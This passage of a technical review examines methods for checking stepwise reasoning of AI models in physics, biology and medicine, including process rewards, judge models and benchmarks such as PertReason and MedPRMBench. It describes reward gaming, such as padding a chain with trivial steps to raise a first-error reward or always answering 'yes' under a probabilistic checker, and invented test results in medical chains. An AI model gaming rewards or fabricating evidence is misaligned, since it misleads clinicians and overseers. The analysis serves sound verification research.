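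The PhysReason method did less well in a later test. Zhao and colleagues had two experts mark 70 solutions and compared the marks with three automatic scores, using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. PRISM-Physics reached 0.35, a language model judge 0.29 and the PhysReason method 0.21. All three correlations are weak, and with only 70 solutions the gap between the first two could easily be chance. The language model judge was also a weak baseline, because it marked each solution only as right or wrong. Finding the first error and giving a fair overall mark are different tasks, which may explain why the PhysReason method did well on the first and poorly on the second.

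Alternative derivations cause trouble for both methods. A student could solve the sphere problem with forces and torques, find an acceleration of 5/7 of *g* sin *θ* on a slope of angle *θ*, and get the right speed without writing an energy equation. The PhysReason method would find nothing in the student's solution to match the energy equation. PRISM-Physics would give full marks because the final answer is correct. But if the student made a slip in the last line, PRISM-Physics would give no credit for the force equations either.

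Other benchmarks rely more heavily on a judge. In *TriPhysBench* (2026), a judge model rates four aspects of a solution, including whether its derivation steps are valid, from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.25. It receives the reference and the model's solution but not the question. The judge in *OmniPhys* (2026) breaks the standard solution into key steps and assesses the reasoning separately from the result. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026) scores engineering solutions by stage and includes only direct prerequisites in its graph to avoid penalizing an early error twice. Identifying the right area of physics was almost uncorrelated with getting the final answer right (0.06), so checking that a chain names the right topic would give a user little evidence that its answer is correct.

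Partial credit for a formula can also mislead. *PHYBench* scores symbolic answers by their edit distance from the correct expression, which gives finer distinctions than marking them right or wrong. But √(2*gh*) differs from √(10*gh*/7) only in a number, so it would score as nearly correct even though the chain ignored rotational kinetic energy.

### Where units come in

Systems that score model output mostly use units to compare answers, not to check every line. *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) has a judge give a separate mark for the unit. The judge accepts equivalent names, such as "newton" and "N", but requires the unit to match the reference if there is one. This would catch an answer in joules to a question about speed, but not a step in the middle of a derivation that adds two terms with different dimensions.

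Units also cause errors in grading. *Scaling Physical Reasoning with the PHYSICS Dataset* reports that existing graders are biased in how they handle units, simplification and numerical precision, and proposes combining fixed rules with a model. PRISM-Physics converts units before comparing formulas, so that 50 Hz matches 50 s⁻¹.

Unlike all these methods, a line-by-line dimensional check would need no reference solution. It is less clear how many errors it would catch. When Zhao and colleagues sorted the first wrong step in each solution into seven types, the most common were false assumptions, mistakes in algebra or calculation, and misunderstandings of the physical process. Unit errors had their own category and were less common than these three. The check would also catch algebra mistakes that make the units inconsistent, but it would miss any false assumption that leads to a dimensionally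 consistent equation.

### Rewarding a late first error

Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Reason, Reward, Refine*, turned the position of the first error into a training reward:

reward = number of the first wrong step / (*n* + 1)

where *n* is the number of steps. In a chain of seven steps, an error at step 2 earns 0.25 and one at step 7 earns 0.875. A chain without errors earns 1.

During training, the model writes a solution, and GPT-4o compares it with the reference and classifies the first error as a misread problem, a misapplied concept or a miscalculation. If the model misread the problem, it has to reread the question. If it misapplied a concept, it receives relevant formulas from a collection. If it miscalculated, it receives the output of Python code that does the calculation correctly. The model then revises its solution, and training reinforces the revision in proportion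 to its reward. The finished model works without GPT-4o.

A model can raise its reward under this formula by padding its answer. If it adds four true but trivial steps before an error at step 2 of 7, the error moves to step 6 of 11 and the reward doubles to 0.5. The required format of seven tagged parts probably limits such padding.

Average accuracy on five benchmarks, in percent:

| | Plain prompting | With retrieved formulas | After training with the reward |
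|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.1 | 53.3 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.5 | 41.1 | 53.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.8 | 51.2 | 64.4 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini 3.8B | 50.5 | 54.3 | 61.5 |

The gains range from 11 to 21 points over plain prompting and from 5 to 13 points over retrieval. The paper's abstract gives narrower ranges of 17–20% and 10–16%. Jaiswal and colleagues trained each model once and did not test the reward without the feedback, so we can't tell from the results how much the formula itself contributed.

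Calculation errors were easier to remove than conceptual ones, and models given the right law still sometimes misapplied it. For Phi, the share of wrong answers with a calculation error fell from 56.9% to 23.5%, while the share with a conceptual error rose from 50.8% to 56.7%, seemingly because other errors became rarer. For Qwen, the share with a conceptual error rose from 38.6% to 66.1% on a benchmark where its accuracy rose from 31% to 50%. This implies that conceptual errors rose from about 27% to 33% of all problems, so a drop in other errors cannot fully explain the change.

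### Checking the physical model

Two training methods from 2026 try to supervise the part that goes wrong in the √(2*gh*) chain. In *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this kind of error "modeling drift", in which the model reasons coherently about a situation that differs from the one in the question. In their example, a ball rolls along a horizontal rail from A to B and then enters an electric field. A model writes that B is higher than A, derives a negative value for the square of a speed, and then sets the electric field to zero to remove the contradiction.

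Formal proof doesn't solve this problem. Yang and colleagues point out that LogicReward, which checks each step with a theorem prover, judges a step only against the premises the model has already adopted. For example, a theorem prover could correctly confirm that *v* = √(2*gh*) follows from *mgh* = *mv*²/2.

Their own method makes the model describe the situation before solving the problem. The model lists the objects and constraints, chooses how to represent them, writes the governing equations and makes a plan. GPT-4o-mini extracts three kinds of fact from this description and from a reference: which law applies to which quantity, which variables link the equations, and which assumptions each equation needs. A program compares the two sets and calculates an F1 score for each kind of fact, and the average of the three scores is the modeling reward, R_M.

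For the solving reward, R_S, the model writes its derivation as pseudocode, which a small language model translates into Python. A program then runs tests built from a library of 147 physical laws, and R_S is the share that pass. Some tests check relations such as conservation of energy, others check that intermediate values agree with each other, and a third group changes an input and checks that the output responds correctly. The total, with R_A for the final answer, is

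R = 0.4 R_M + 0.4 R_S + 0.2 R_A

An energy test for the rolling sphere would substitute *v* = √(2*gh*) into the translational and rotational kinetic energies. Their sum would be 1.4*mgh* instead of *mgh*, so the chain would fail. The chain would pass a test that raised the height by 10% and checked only the ratio of the new speed to the old one, because the wrong constant cancels in that ratio.

The researchers trained three models and tested them on 120 held-out PhysReason problems. Accuracy, in percent:

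| | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Reward for the answer only | 30.4 | 32.8 | 22.5 |
| Best reward from a judge model | 32.6 | 37.1 | 23.0 |
| Combined reward R | 44.8 | 47.9 | 30.6 |

Leaving out either R_M or R_S lowered the 8B model's score by 3 to 4 points, so the two overlap a good deal. The model first learned from solutions rewritten in the new format. Without that stage, it scored 37.3%, compared with 31.4% for a model that also skipped it and was rewarded by a judge that could see the reference reasoning. This shrinks the advantage of the new rewards to about 6 points.

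The tests completely rejected only 4.9% of the correct solutions that ran successfully, but the false-positive rate was 15.8%. One correct solution about a gas cycle scored 0.56 because it counted work done on the gas as positive, while the tests counted work done by the gas as positive. A chain about an electrical circuit passed every test even though its final answer gave the bandwidth as *R*/(2*L*) instead of *R*/*L*. A unit check would also have missed this error because both expressions have the same dimensions, but a symbolic check would have caught it because the chain had already written the two frequencies whose difference is the bandwidth.

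Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning*, first measured how much the physical setup matters. They gave a small model the same 400 problems under three conditions. It solved 72 without a setup, 80 after writing its own and 154 with a setup from a stronger model. This suggests the setup was a major obstacle, although the setups include equations, so the stronger model may also have done some of the solving.

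For training, they derived 8 to 12 criteria per problem from a checked setup and had a judge model grade each attempt against them. The reward adds this grade to marks for the answer and the format. On PhysReason, Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 25.0% to 32.1%, compared with 28.7% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Qwen3-VL-8B reached 53.3%, slightly below the 54.0% from ordinary reinforcement learning. (It started at 51.8%, far above the 30.0% that Yang and colleagues report for the same model, so scores from the two papers are not comparable.)

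Most of the benefit came from showing the model examples of good setups. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing those examples lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks by 3.7 points, while removing the criteria lowered it by 1.3. Zhang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria may not cover valid alternative formulations. For example, if the criteria for the rolling sphere required an energy equation, a correct solution based on forces and torques would lose marks.

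## Checking biology reasoning against databases, models and experiments

Mismatched units or a missing atom can reveal a wrong step in physics or chemistry even when the answer is unknown. Biology has few laws that allow such automatic checks, so verifiers compare biological claims with curated databases, other models' predictions, or experimental results.

Suppose a reasoning chain says, "Knocking out ESR1 lowers cyclin D1, which slows growth." ESR1 is the gene for the main oestrogen receptor, and cyclin D1 is a protein that pushes cells to divide. The chain is right for MCF7, a line of breast cancer cells that depend on oestrogen. Each source can confirm only part of it:

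| Link | Curated database | Predictive model | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing the receptor makes the cyclin D1 gene less active | The receptor can activate this gene | Estimated effect in a given cell line | RNA measurement in that cell line |
| A less active gene means less protein | General rule only | Usually out of scope | Protein measurement |
| Less cyclin D1 slows growth | Cyclin D1 promotes division | Usually out of scope | Growth test, repeated with cyclin D1 restored |

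The repeated growth test matters because losing the receptor affects many genes. If growth recovers when researchers restore cyclin D1 alone, the drop in cyclin D1 probably caused the slower growth.

The first link fails in cells that don't make the receptor. It may also fail in MCF7 cells grown without oestrogen, because their receptors are already mostly inactive. The last link fails in many tumour cells that have lost the gene RB1, because cyclin D1 promotes division mainly by disabling RB1's protein. As with medical knowledge graphs, the chain can be wrong for a particular case even when every fact in the database is correct.

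### GeneAgent: looking up claims about genes

Experiments often produce a list of genes whose activity changed together, and researchers want to know what process the genes share. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GeneAgent*, built a system that proposes an answer and checks it:

1. GPT-4 names the process and writes several paragraphs about what the genes do.
2. It turns the name into claims, for example that six genes, including HRAS and KRAS, take part in signalling from a certain family of growth receptors.
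3. A checking agent uses the gene symbols to query 18 databases. It labels each claim supported, partially supported or refuted.
4. GPT-4 revises the name and the text, and the agent checks the revised version before GPT-4 writes the final one.

The system produced 15,903 claims on 1,106 gene sets. The agent classified 84% as supported, 1% as partially supported and 8% as refuted, and gave no clear verdict on most of the rest.

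Human annotators reviewed 132 verdicts from ten gene sets and judged 92% correct. They checked whether each verdict followed from the evidence the agent had retrieved, so a verdict based on a wrong or irrelevant database entry could still count as correct. The figure also doesn't distinguish missed errors from false alarms. The agent refuted 28 of the 132 claims, and if all ten faulty verdicts were refutations, more than a third of its refutations would have been faulty.

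Wang and colleagues report that the agent rejected some accurate names because the databases had too little information, and endorsed some poor ones after consulting a database that did not suit the claim. On the largest group of gene sets, the names' average similarity to the correct name rose only modestly, from 0.689 for GPT-4 alone to 0.705. The number of near-exact names across all the sets rose more, from 104 to 170. The study used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and a current model would probably make fewer errors for the agent to correct.

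For one gene set from a mouse melanoma cell line, GeneAgent named the process "bacterial invasion of epithelial cells", which exactly matched the reference name. GPT-4 alone had suggested a form of membrane uptake and the remodelling of the cell's internal skeleton. The database groups the genes under bacterial invasion because bacteria exploit this machinery to enter cells, but the label doesn't account for the type of cell. The tumour cells were presumably not infected, so GPT-4's answer may describe them better.

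GeneAgent checks steps by judging claims one at a time, but it does not check whether one claim follows from another. For the ESR1 chain, it could confirm what the receptor and cyclin D1 generally do, but not that losing the receptor slows growth through cyclin D1.

### rBio: rewards from a model's predictions

A model that predicts experimental results can answer questions about a specific cell line. In *rbio1*, Istrate, Milletari and colleagues used such predictions to train rBio, a reasoning model with 3 billion parameters. They tested it on PerturbQA, a benchmark based on experiments in four human cell lines. In each experiment, researchers knocked down one gene (reduced its activity) and measured the activity of others. A typical question is whether knocking down AARS in HepG2 liver cancer cells is likely to change the activity of ATAD2B.

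*Reasoning with cells*, the announcement by rBio's developers at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, describes rBio as learning from virtual-cell models, which simulate how cells behave. In the main PerturbQA experiments, the checker is a small neural network that learns from real experiments in three cell lines and predicts the results for the fourth. The checker therefore still relies on experimental data, but from other cell lines.

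The checker gives a probability *p* that the effect exists. In the simplest version of the reward, "yes" earns *p* and "no" earns 1 − *p*. Suppose the checker gives 0.7 to an effect that does not exist. The wrong answer then earns 0.7 and the right one 0.3, so training reinforces the error. If the model says "yes" a fraction *q* of the time, its average reward is

0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q*

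This is highest when *q* is 1, so the model learns to say "yes" every time instead of expressing 70% confidence. If the checker's probabilities are accurate, that is the best policy for a yes-or-no test and gets 70 of 100 such questions right, but the other 30 answers are wrong and show no sign of doubt.

The training method can remove the checker's uncertainty in another way. As in FaithMed's training, an answer's advantage is its difference from the group average divided by the group's standard deviation. Here are two groups of four answers, each with two "yes" and two "no":

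| Checker's probability | Reward for "yes" | Reward for "no" | Standard deviation | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.40 | +1 and −1 |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.01 | +1 and −1 |

Dividing rewards by their spread within a group gives a prediction barely better than a coin flip as much influence as a confident one. rBio's reward also includes marks for format and mentioning the right genes. If those marks differ within a group, they widen the spread and reduce the influence of an uncertain prediction. Subtracting the average without dividing by the spread, as in Med-TIV's training, would preserve the difference in confidence.

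A checker's random errors partly cancel out over many questions, but its systematic errors do not. For instance, a checker trained only on cells without the oestrogen receptor would have no data on what ESR1 does in MCF7.

Istrate and colleagues also trained a version on experimental results from all four cell lines. With a prompt to reason step by step, the two versions scored as follows, in percent:

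| Source of the reward | Real effects found | Absent effects correctly rejected | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 87.2 | 94.3 | 78.6 |
| Checker's predictions | 87.3 | 90.6 | 71.4 |

The model trained on predictions finds as many real effects as the other version but reports more false ones. The scores imply that about 40% of the effects it predicts are not real, compared with about 28% for the other. This difference could matter a great deal to a laboratory choosing which predictions to test.

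A larger virtual-cell model would not necessarily be a better checker. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven deep-learning models, five of them large and pretrained, and none beat the simple baselines. *Systema* reports that predicting the average response to all perturbations does about as well as established methods. A checker could therefore score well by learning which genes tend to change in any experiment, even if it predicts poorly what is specific to a particular knockdown. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that large pretrained models do better on some newer measures and describes the question as open.

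rBio's main reward checks only the final yes or no. The marks for mentioning genes do not depend on what the chain says about them, so the model could get the answer right and invent the mechanism.

### PertReason: scoring each link

*PertReason* (Kim, Gao and colleagues, 2026) scores the intermediate steps. Each question names a cell type, a drug or genetic change, and a gene. The model predicts whether the gene's activity will rise, fall or stay the same, and lists the mechanism behind its prediction as links such as "MAPK1 activates HIF1A".

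The reference mechanisms come from a graph of gene interactions. A program gives less weight to links between genes that are barely active in the untreated cell, then searches for paths from the drug or genetic change to the gene in question. It counts activation as +1 and inhibition as −1 and multiplies the signs along each path. If a drug inhibits MAPK1, MAPK1 activates HIF1A, and HIF1A activates the gene LZIC, the product is −1 and LZIC should fall. For genes that changed, the program keeps only paths whose sign matches the direction of the change. A match is weak evidence that the cell uses the path, because a path with random signs would match about half the time.

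The main step score is the share of reference links that the model recovers. Kim and colleagues count a mechanism as correct if its links connect the cause to the gene and include at least half of the reference links. They tested models with and without candidate paths in the prompt. Results in percent, where guessing would give an accuracy of about 33:

| | Accuracy | Reference links recovered | Right answer, wrong mechanism | Wrong answer, right mechanism |
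|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no paths | 34.3 | 13.5 | 26.9 | 3.2 |
| Trained version, no paths | 69.5 | 39.2 | 42.4 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, with paths | 36.4 | 84.0 | 2.6 | 52.6 |
| Trained version, with paths | 70.4 | 97.9 | 0.8 | 27.7 |

Adding paths to the prompt greatly improved Qwen3-4B's mechanisms but barely changed its accuracy, so the model was probably copying links without working out their effect. The results without paths are a better measure of a model's own knowledge. Without paths, the trained version often gave a right answer with a mechanism that failed the test. On a smaller set of questions, also without paths, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an accuracy of 44.0% and recovered 22.5% of the links.

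A mechanism that fails the test may still be right. A biology expert compared 160 reference paths with the published literature. In percent:

| | Drugs | Genetic changes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path supported | 72.5 | 43.8 | 58.1 |
| Path uncertain | 22.5 | 55.0 | 38.8 |
| Path unsupported | 5.0 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| Evidence from the exact cell type or context | 41.2 | 12.5 | 26.9 |

The expert recorded support for every necessary link in only 26% of the paths. The true share could be higher, because the expert checked every link in only 100 paths. A model can therefore lose marks for omitting a link that nobody has demonstrated in that kind of cell.

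Kim and colleagues also used a rule-based review to score deliberately corrupted mechanisms. These got a perfect score for coherence but only 0.05 out of 1 for biological support, compared with 0.87 for the trained model's mechanisms. A verifier that checked only whether the links connect would have accepted the corrupted mechanisms.

### One drug in three kinds of cell

One of the published cases concerns IN1451, a compound that inhibits MAPK1, and its effect on LZIC in three kinds of immune cell:

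| Cell type | Measured change in LZIC | Trained model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Myeloid cells | Falls | MAPK1 no longer supports LZIC through HIF1A |
| T cells | Falls | MAPK1 no longer supports LZIC through ETS1 |
| Natural killer cells | None | LZIC is barely active to begin with |

Before training, the model predicted a rise in all three because it took HIF1A to be a repressor of LZIC.

A database could list the routes through HIF1A and ETS1 without showing which one matters in a given cell. The experiment shows the outcome in each cell type but not the route that produced it. To test the explanation for T cells, researchers could disable ETS1 and see whether the drug still lowers LZIC.

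Even the result for natural killer cells is less certain than it appears in the table. The benchmark labels a gene "unchanged" if a statistical test finds no clear difference (a p-value above 0.1), but the test can miss a real difference, especially a small fall in a gene that is barely active.

### Step scores without verified steps

In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) trained a process reward model on 351,000 reasoning chains about gene knockdowns, containing 4.2 million steps. They used models rather than experts to label the steps. A Qwen model judged each step under three prompts and was given the right answer each time. Smaller Qwen models also wrote eight continuations from each step, and a majority vote among all these sources determined the final label.

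Rollout labels are especially vulnerable to guessing here because every question has only two answers. A model guessing at random would get at least four of eight continuations right 64% of the time, and at least five right 36% of the time. The judge's votes may correct some of these labels, but the known answer can also influence the judge.

When the verifier picked the best of eight chains, average F1 was 68.5%, compared with 57.8% for majority voting. This is a large gain in final predictions, but Chan and colleagues did not measure how often the verifier judges a step correctly. They also treat the final answer as the last step, so the verifier may have learned partly to recognise likely answers.

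Other biology models write out their reasoning but are trained or evaluated on their final answers. *BioReason* reports how accurately a combined DNA and language model predicts disease pathways. The model's successor for proteins was trained by reinforcement learning on proteins whose functions are known from experiments, according to Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro*. Neither the accuracy figures nor the training method shows whether the intermediate steps are right.

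### Finding the wrong step in a protocol

Laboratory protocols are easier to check step by step because they are written as a sequence of actions. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) describes an earlier test, BioLP-bench, in which a model has to identify the step responsible for a critical mistake inserted into a protocol. BioProBench, a larger benchmark, includes tasks on correcting errors and putting steps in order. GPT-5 scored 67.7% on error correction and got the order exactly right 48.9% of the time, according to *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (2025). The protocol model introduced in that paper did better on error correction, but its training data partly overlap with the benchmark.

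These tests check the steps of a procedure, not the reasoning behind it, and a step can be sound in general but wrong for a particular experiment. *BenchBench-Protocol* comes closer to this problem with 149 tasks based on changes scientists made to published protocols during real work. Such changes rarely have one right answer, so graders use weighted criteria. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on requests from working scientists, describes this as giving up a clean answer key for realism. For the ESR1 chain, the criteria would have to cover the growth medium. Growing MCF7 cells without oestrogen is routine in some experiments, but here it could hide the effect the researchers want to measure.

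## Plausible but unsupported steps when no answer can be checked

Answer keys, databases and experiments give a verifier something outside the reasoning chain to compare a step with. A doctor reading a model's advice about a new patient may have only the chain and the patient's notes. From these, the doctor can often tell whether a step has support, but not whether it is true. A plausible but unsupported step may be true or false, and someone should find out which before anyone acts on it.

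Suppose a woman arrives at hospital with a fever, a cough and a shadow on her chest X-ray. Her notes list a penicillin allergy but do not mention smoking or any kidney test.

| | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| True | "She has pneumonia." (The symptoms and the X-ray point to it.) | "Her kidneys work normally." (They do, but nobody has tested them.) |
| False | "She is allergic to penicillin." (Her notes list the allergy, but a virus caused the childhood rash behind that entry.) | "She has never smoked." (She smokes, but nobody asked.) |

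All four statements would sound plausible to a doctor. The doctor could tell the two columns apart by reading the notes, but would need new information, such as a blood test or an allergy test, to tell the rows apart. A doctor who used the statement about her kidneys to set a drug dose would get the dose right by luck. Labels that record only factual errors, like those used to train PULSE, would not flag that statement.

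### An invented test result and a correct diagnosis

One chain in *MedPRMBench* concerns a patient with an immature teratoma, a tumour that grows from germ cells. Step 5 of the corrupted version gives a result for AFP (alpha-fetoprotein), a blood protein that some germ cell tumours produce, but the question contains no such result. Steps 8 and 9 use the result again, and the chain still reaches the correct diagnosis.

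A check of the final answer would pass this chain. Rollout labels and a judge with a reference rationale probably would too, since neither penalises an addition that leaves the answer unchanged. But the invented AFP measurement could still harm the patient. Doctors use AFP to follow some of these tumours after treatment, and a doctor who believed the laboratory had already measured it might not order the test.

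The invented value might match the patient's real one, but it would still be unsupported because it can't be derived from the question.

*MedPRMBench* has an error type for invented test results, medical history and guideline content. In another of its examples, a chain concludes that contrast dye is safe for a patient's kidneys because their creatinine is normal, but the question gives no creatinine result. The benchmark's trained verifier caught most steps with this type of error, but it made little use of the question, so it probably relied more on wording than on searching for the missing result. A simple program that looked up every reported test in the patient's notes would check for these errors more directly.

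*To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) includes this kind of tracing in a rubric for reasoning chains. A chain fails if it introduces a number or assumption that a reader cannot trace to the question or an earlier step. It also fails for "reverse engineering", abruptly stating the correct answer without enough reasoning to reach it. In the teratoma chain, a reader could trace the AFP result in step 8 to step 5, so only step 5 would show where the problem began.

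### Why diagnosis invites unsupported steps

Diagnosis mostly works by inference to the best explanation (abduction), as in the scurvy case, so its conclusions can be false even if every premise is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) points out that a new premise can also undo such an inference without contradicting the old ones. Bleeding gums and bruises may suggest scurvy, but if a blood test then finds leukaemia cells, scurvy is no longer the best explanation, even though the gums still bleed. A verifier that required strict entailment would reject almost every diagnostic step.

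The philosopher Bas van Fraassen warned that inference to the best explanation may select "the best of a bad lot" if nobody has thought of the true explanation. A verifier can confirm that scurvy explains a patient's findings better than nerve damage does and still miss a third disease that is the actual cause.

*Toward an epistemic grounding of clinical reasoning* describes diagnosis as a cycle in which clinicians propose an explanation, work out what else they should find if it is right, and then look for those findings. The AFP error amounts to skipping the last stage and recording a result nobody obtained. A model inserted that error on instruction, but models could easily make it unprompted, because published cases that mention a suspected tumour usually go on to report the test results.

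### Inference and overstatement

A useful verifier has to reject inventions but accept reasonable inferences that the evidence does not strictly entail. Doctors' notes need such inferences because a diagnosis goes beyond what the patient said. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that studies of model-written clinical text have typically applied strict factual criteria that leave no room for medical inference.

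Unsupported steps can be hard to distinguish from reasonable inferences. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) gives the example of a patient who mentions a cough and receives a diagnosis of diabetes insipidus, a disorder that causes excessive urination. A model's summary adds that the cough is probably a secondary symptom of the diabetes insipidus. This reads like ordinary clinical inference, but the doctor never connected the two, and the next clinician might neglect a separate lung disease because of it.

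The paper's method scores each sentence using the model's attention, the internal weights that link new text to earlier text. The scores fell from 0.025 for the first sentence, which was supported, to 0.015 for the one about the cough. But they fell with every sentence in between, so we can't tell from this example whether a low score reflects missing support or just a later position in the text.

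*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) sorts claims by how they go beyond a quoted source. Suppose a guideline says that doctors may consider a kidney scan for children with repeated infections:

| Claim | Problem |
|---|---|
| "Doctors should scan children with repeated infections." | Strength inflation: "may consider" has become "should" |
| "Doctors may consider a scan for any child with an infection." | Scope inflation: the condition has disappeared |
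| "The scan is painless." | Unsupported addition: the guideline does not mention pain |

The judge first decides whether the quotation makes the point at all. If it does not, the claim is an unsupported addition, however confident it sounds. Checking this first distinguishes missing evidence from misused evidence. The claim about pain may need only another source, whereas the first two claims misstate the source they cite.

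### UroReason: real cases without an answer key

Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, tested verifiers on 40 real paediatric urology cases from their benchmark, UroReason, which has no answer options. A small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, read each patient's history, examination findings and test results, recommended the next step and explained why. The researchers split its explanations into 305 segments of about 40 words each.

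Two physicians, one of them a paediatric urologist with more than 25 years of experience, labelled 160 segments correct, 74 incorrect and 71 uncertain. "Uncertain" covers segments that are vague, hedged, overconfident or only partly true. For scoring, Kohli and colleagues group these with the incorrect segments as untrustworthy, for a total of 145. They reason that a partly true statement can mislead a doctor by leaving out something important. This grouping makes sense if the purpose is to decide which segments a doctor doesn't need to review.

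The physicians judged whether each segment was clinically appropriate, supported by the case and safe to trust, so a well-supported but unwise recommendation would also be labeled problematic. Kohli and colleagues do not report how often the two physicians agreed, although almost half of the problematic labels come from segments rated uncertain.

Kohli and colleagues first prompted eight language models to judge the segments directly. The models accepted 82% to 99% of the sound segments but rejected only 4% to 43% of the problematic ones. They conclude that models used as judges accept fluent clinical prose too readily.

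The judges' instructions may explain part of this result. They listed inappropriate, unsupported, contradicted and inconsistent steps as grounds for rejection, but didn't specify that hedged or partly true steps also counted as wrong. A judge that rejected all 74 incorrect segments and accepted all 71 uncertain ones would have scored only 51%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 59 problematic segments, which could include most of the incorrect ones. The instructions cannot explain the result of the weakest judge, Qwen3-30B, which rejected only 6 problematic segments and so missed at least 68 of the 74 incorrect ones.

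Judges can also be too strict. On *MedPRMBench*, Claude Opus 4.5 caught most of the wrong steps but also rejected nearly a third of the correct ones. The models and prompts differ between *MedPRMBench* and UroReason, and so do the kinds of errors. The inserted errors in *MedPRMBench* are mostly definite mistakes, while many problematic segments in UroReason are too vague or incomplete to rely on.

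### Searching backwards for support

Kohli and colleagues' alternative, which they call an audit, gives the language model a narrower task. The model labels individual links between segments, and a program then works out which segments have support:

1. The program numbers the patient's case as segment 1 and the model's own segments from 2 onwards.
2. For each segment, it assembles possible premises from one or two earlier segments at a time.
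3. A language model receives only the premises and the segment. It labels the link "entailment" if the premises establish the segment, "implied" if they make it a natural next thought, "neutral" if they give it too little support, and "contradiction" if they conflict with it.
4. The program builds a graph from the entailment and implied links. It drops an implied link if the nearest premise is three or more segments back, because weak links over a distance often reflect only a shared topic.
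5. The program searches backwards from each segment. A segment needs only one set of premises, but every premise in that set needs support of its own, all the way back to the case.

A segment is supported if the search reaches the case, unsupported if it has links but none leads to a complete chain of support, and an orphan if it has no usable links. The audit accepts only supported segments, and a contradiction counts against a segment.

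One case concerns a boy whose testicular pain faded over about a week and a half. He has a mild varicocele (enlarged veins in the scrotum) and a narrowed urethral opening. Some of the segments in the model's explanation:

| Segment | Physicians | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| 3. The pain suggests a benign vascular or mechanical cause. | Problematic: too vague | Supported |
| 4. A varicocele can sometimes cause a dull ache. | Correct | Supported |
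| 5. Without fever or sudden severe pain, an emergency is unlikely. | Correct | Orphan |
| 8. The boy needs reassurance and periodic monitoring. | Problematic | Unsupported |
| 10. He needs no further imaging or surgical referral. | Incorrect: he needs a yearly ultrasound | Unsupported |

Segment 8 has one possible set of premises, segments 4 and 5. Segment 4 leads back to the case but segment 5 is an orphan, so the search fails. The recommendation did deserve a flag, but the audit's reason was poor, because the physicians had accepted segment 5. They objected that the boy's urinary stream needed assessment and that he might need surgery on the narrowed opening.

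The distance rule may explain why segment 5 became an orphan. The case is segment 1, so from segment 4 onwards the program drops any implied link that comes from the case alone. Clinical explanations take most of their evidence from the case, and most of their links are implied, so the rule could be creating many orphans.

### Whether the audit beats a judge

Kohli and colleagues score verifiers by balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of sound segments accepted (*a*) and the share of problematic segments rejected (*b*):

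balanced F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

A coin flip scores 0.50. With four different models labelling the links, the audit scored between 0.55 and 0.58. The last column below adds the plain average of *a* and *b*:

| | Sound segments accepted | Problematic segments rejected | Balanced F1 | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit with GPT-OSS-120B | 52.5% | 64.1% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Audit with Gemma 4 | 51.9% | 60.7% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
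| Audit with Qwen3-30B | 59.4% | 51.0% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.4-mini as judge | 81.9% | 43.4% | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 90.0% | 40.7% | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 4 as judge | 98.8% | 22.8% | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-30B as judge | 95.6% | 4.1% | 0.08 | 0.50 |

The best audit scores only slightly higher than the best judge (0.577 against 0.568), and with 305 segments the difference could easily be chance. The audit also rejects nearly half of the sound segments. The large improvements for open models, such as Qwen3-30B's rise from 0.08 to 0.55, come mostly from rejecting far more segments. This raises balanced F1 sharply because the metric is low for any verifier that is much better at one task than the other. On the plain average, Gemma 4 did better as a judge than as part of the audit.

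A doctor would probably find Claude Sonnet 4.6 more useful than the best audit. The percentages imply that about 79% of the segments Claude flags are problematic, compared with 55% of those the audit flags and 48% of all segments. The segments they accept are sound at about the same rate (63% for Claude and 62% for the audit). Rejecting a random quarter of the segments Claude accepted would raise its expected balanced F1 to about 0.61, higher than any version of the audit, even though random rejections add no information.

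Unlike a bare verdict, the audit shows readers where the support ends. Kohli and colleagues used this to compare medicine with 100 problems from Hard2Verify, a benchmark of Olympiad mathematics. Depending on the model that labelled the links, 26% to 32% of segments were orphans in mathematics and 38% to 46% in medicine. Unsupported segments made up 23% to 33% of the total in mathematics and 6% to 10% in medicine. The researchers conclude that mathematical reasoning more often breaks partway along a chain, while clinical reasoning more often contains claims with no anchor.

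The total share of rejected segments was slightly lower in medicine. The distance rule may also explain some of the change, because it exempts entailment, which is more common in mathematics.

### A coherent chain from a false premise

The audit can't detect a false premise that the chain uses consistently. If the notes wrongly list a penicillin allergy, every step that follows from the allergy can pass, including a recommendation for a less effective antibiotic. Kohli and colleagues state this limit. The audit would be more likely to catch the invented AFP result, which has no source in the case and should become an orphan.

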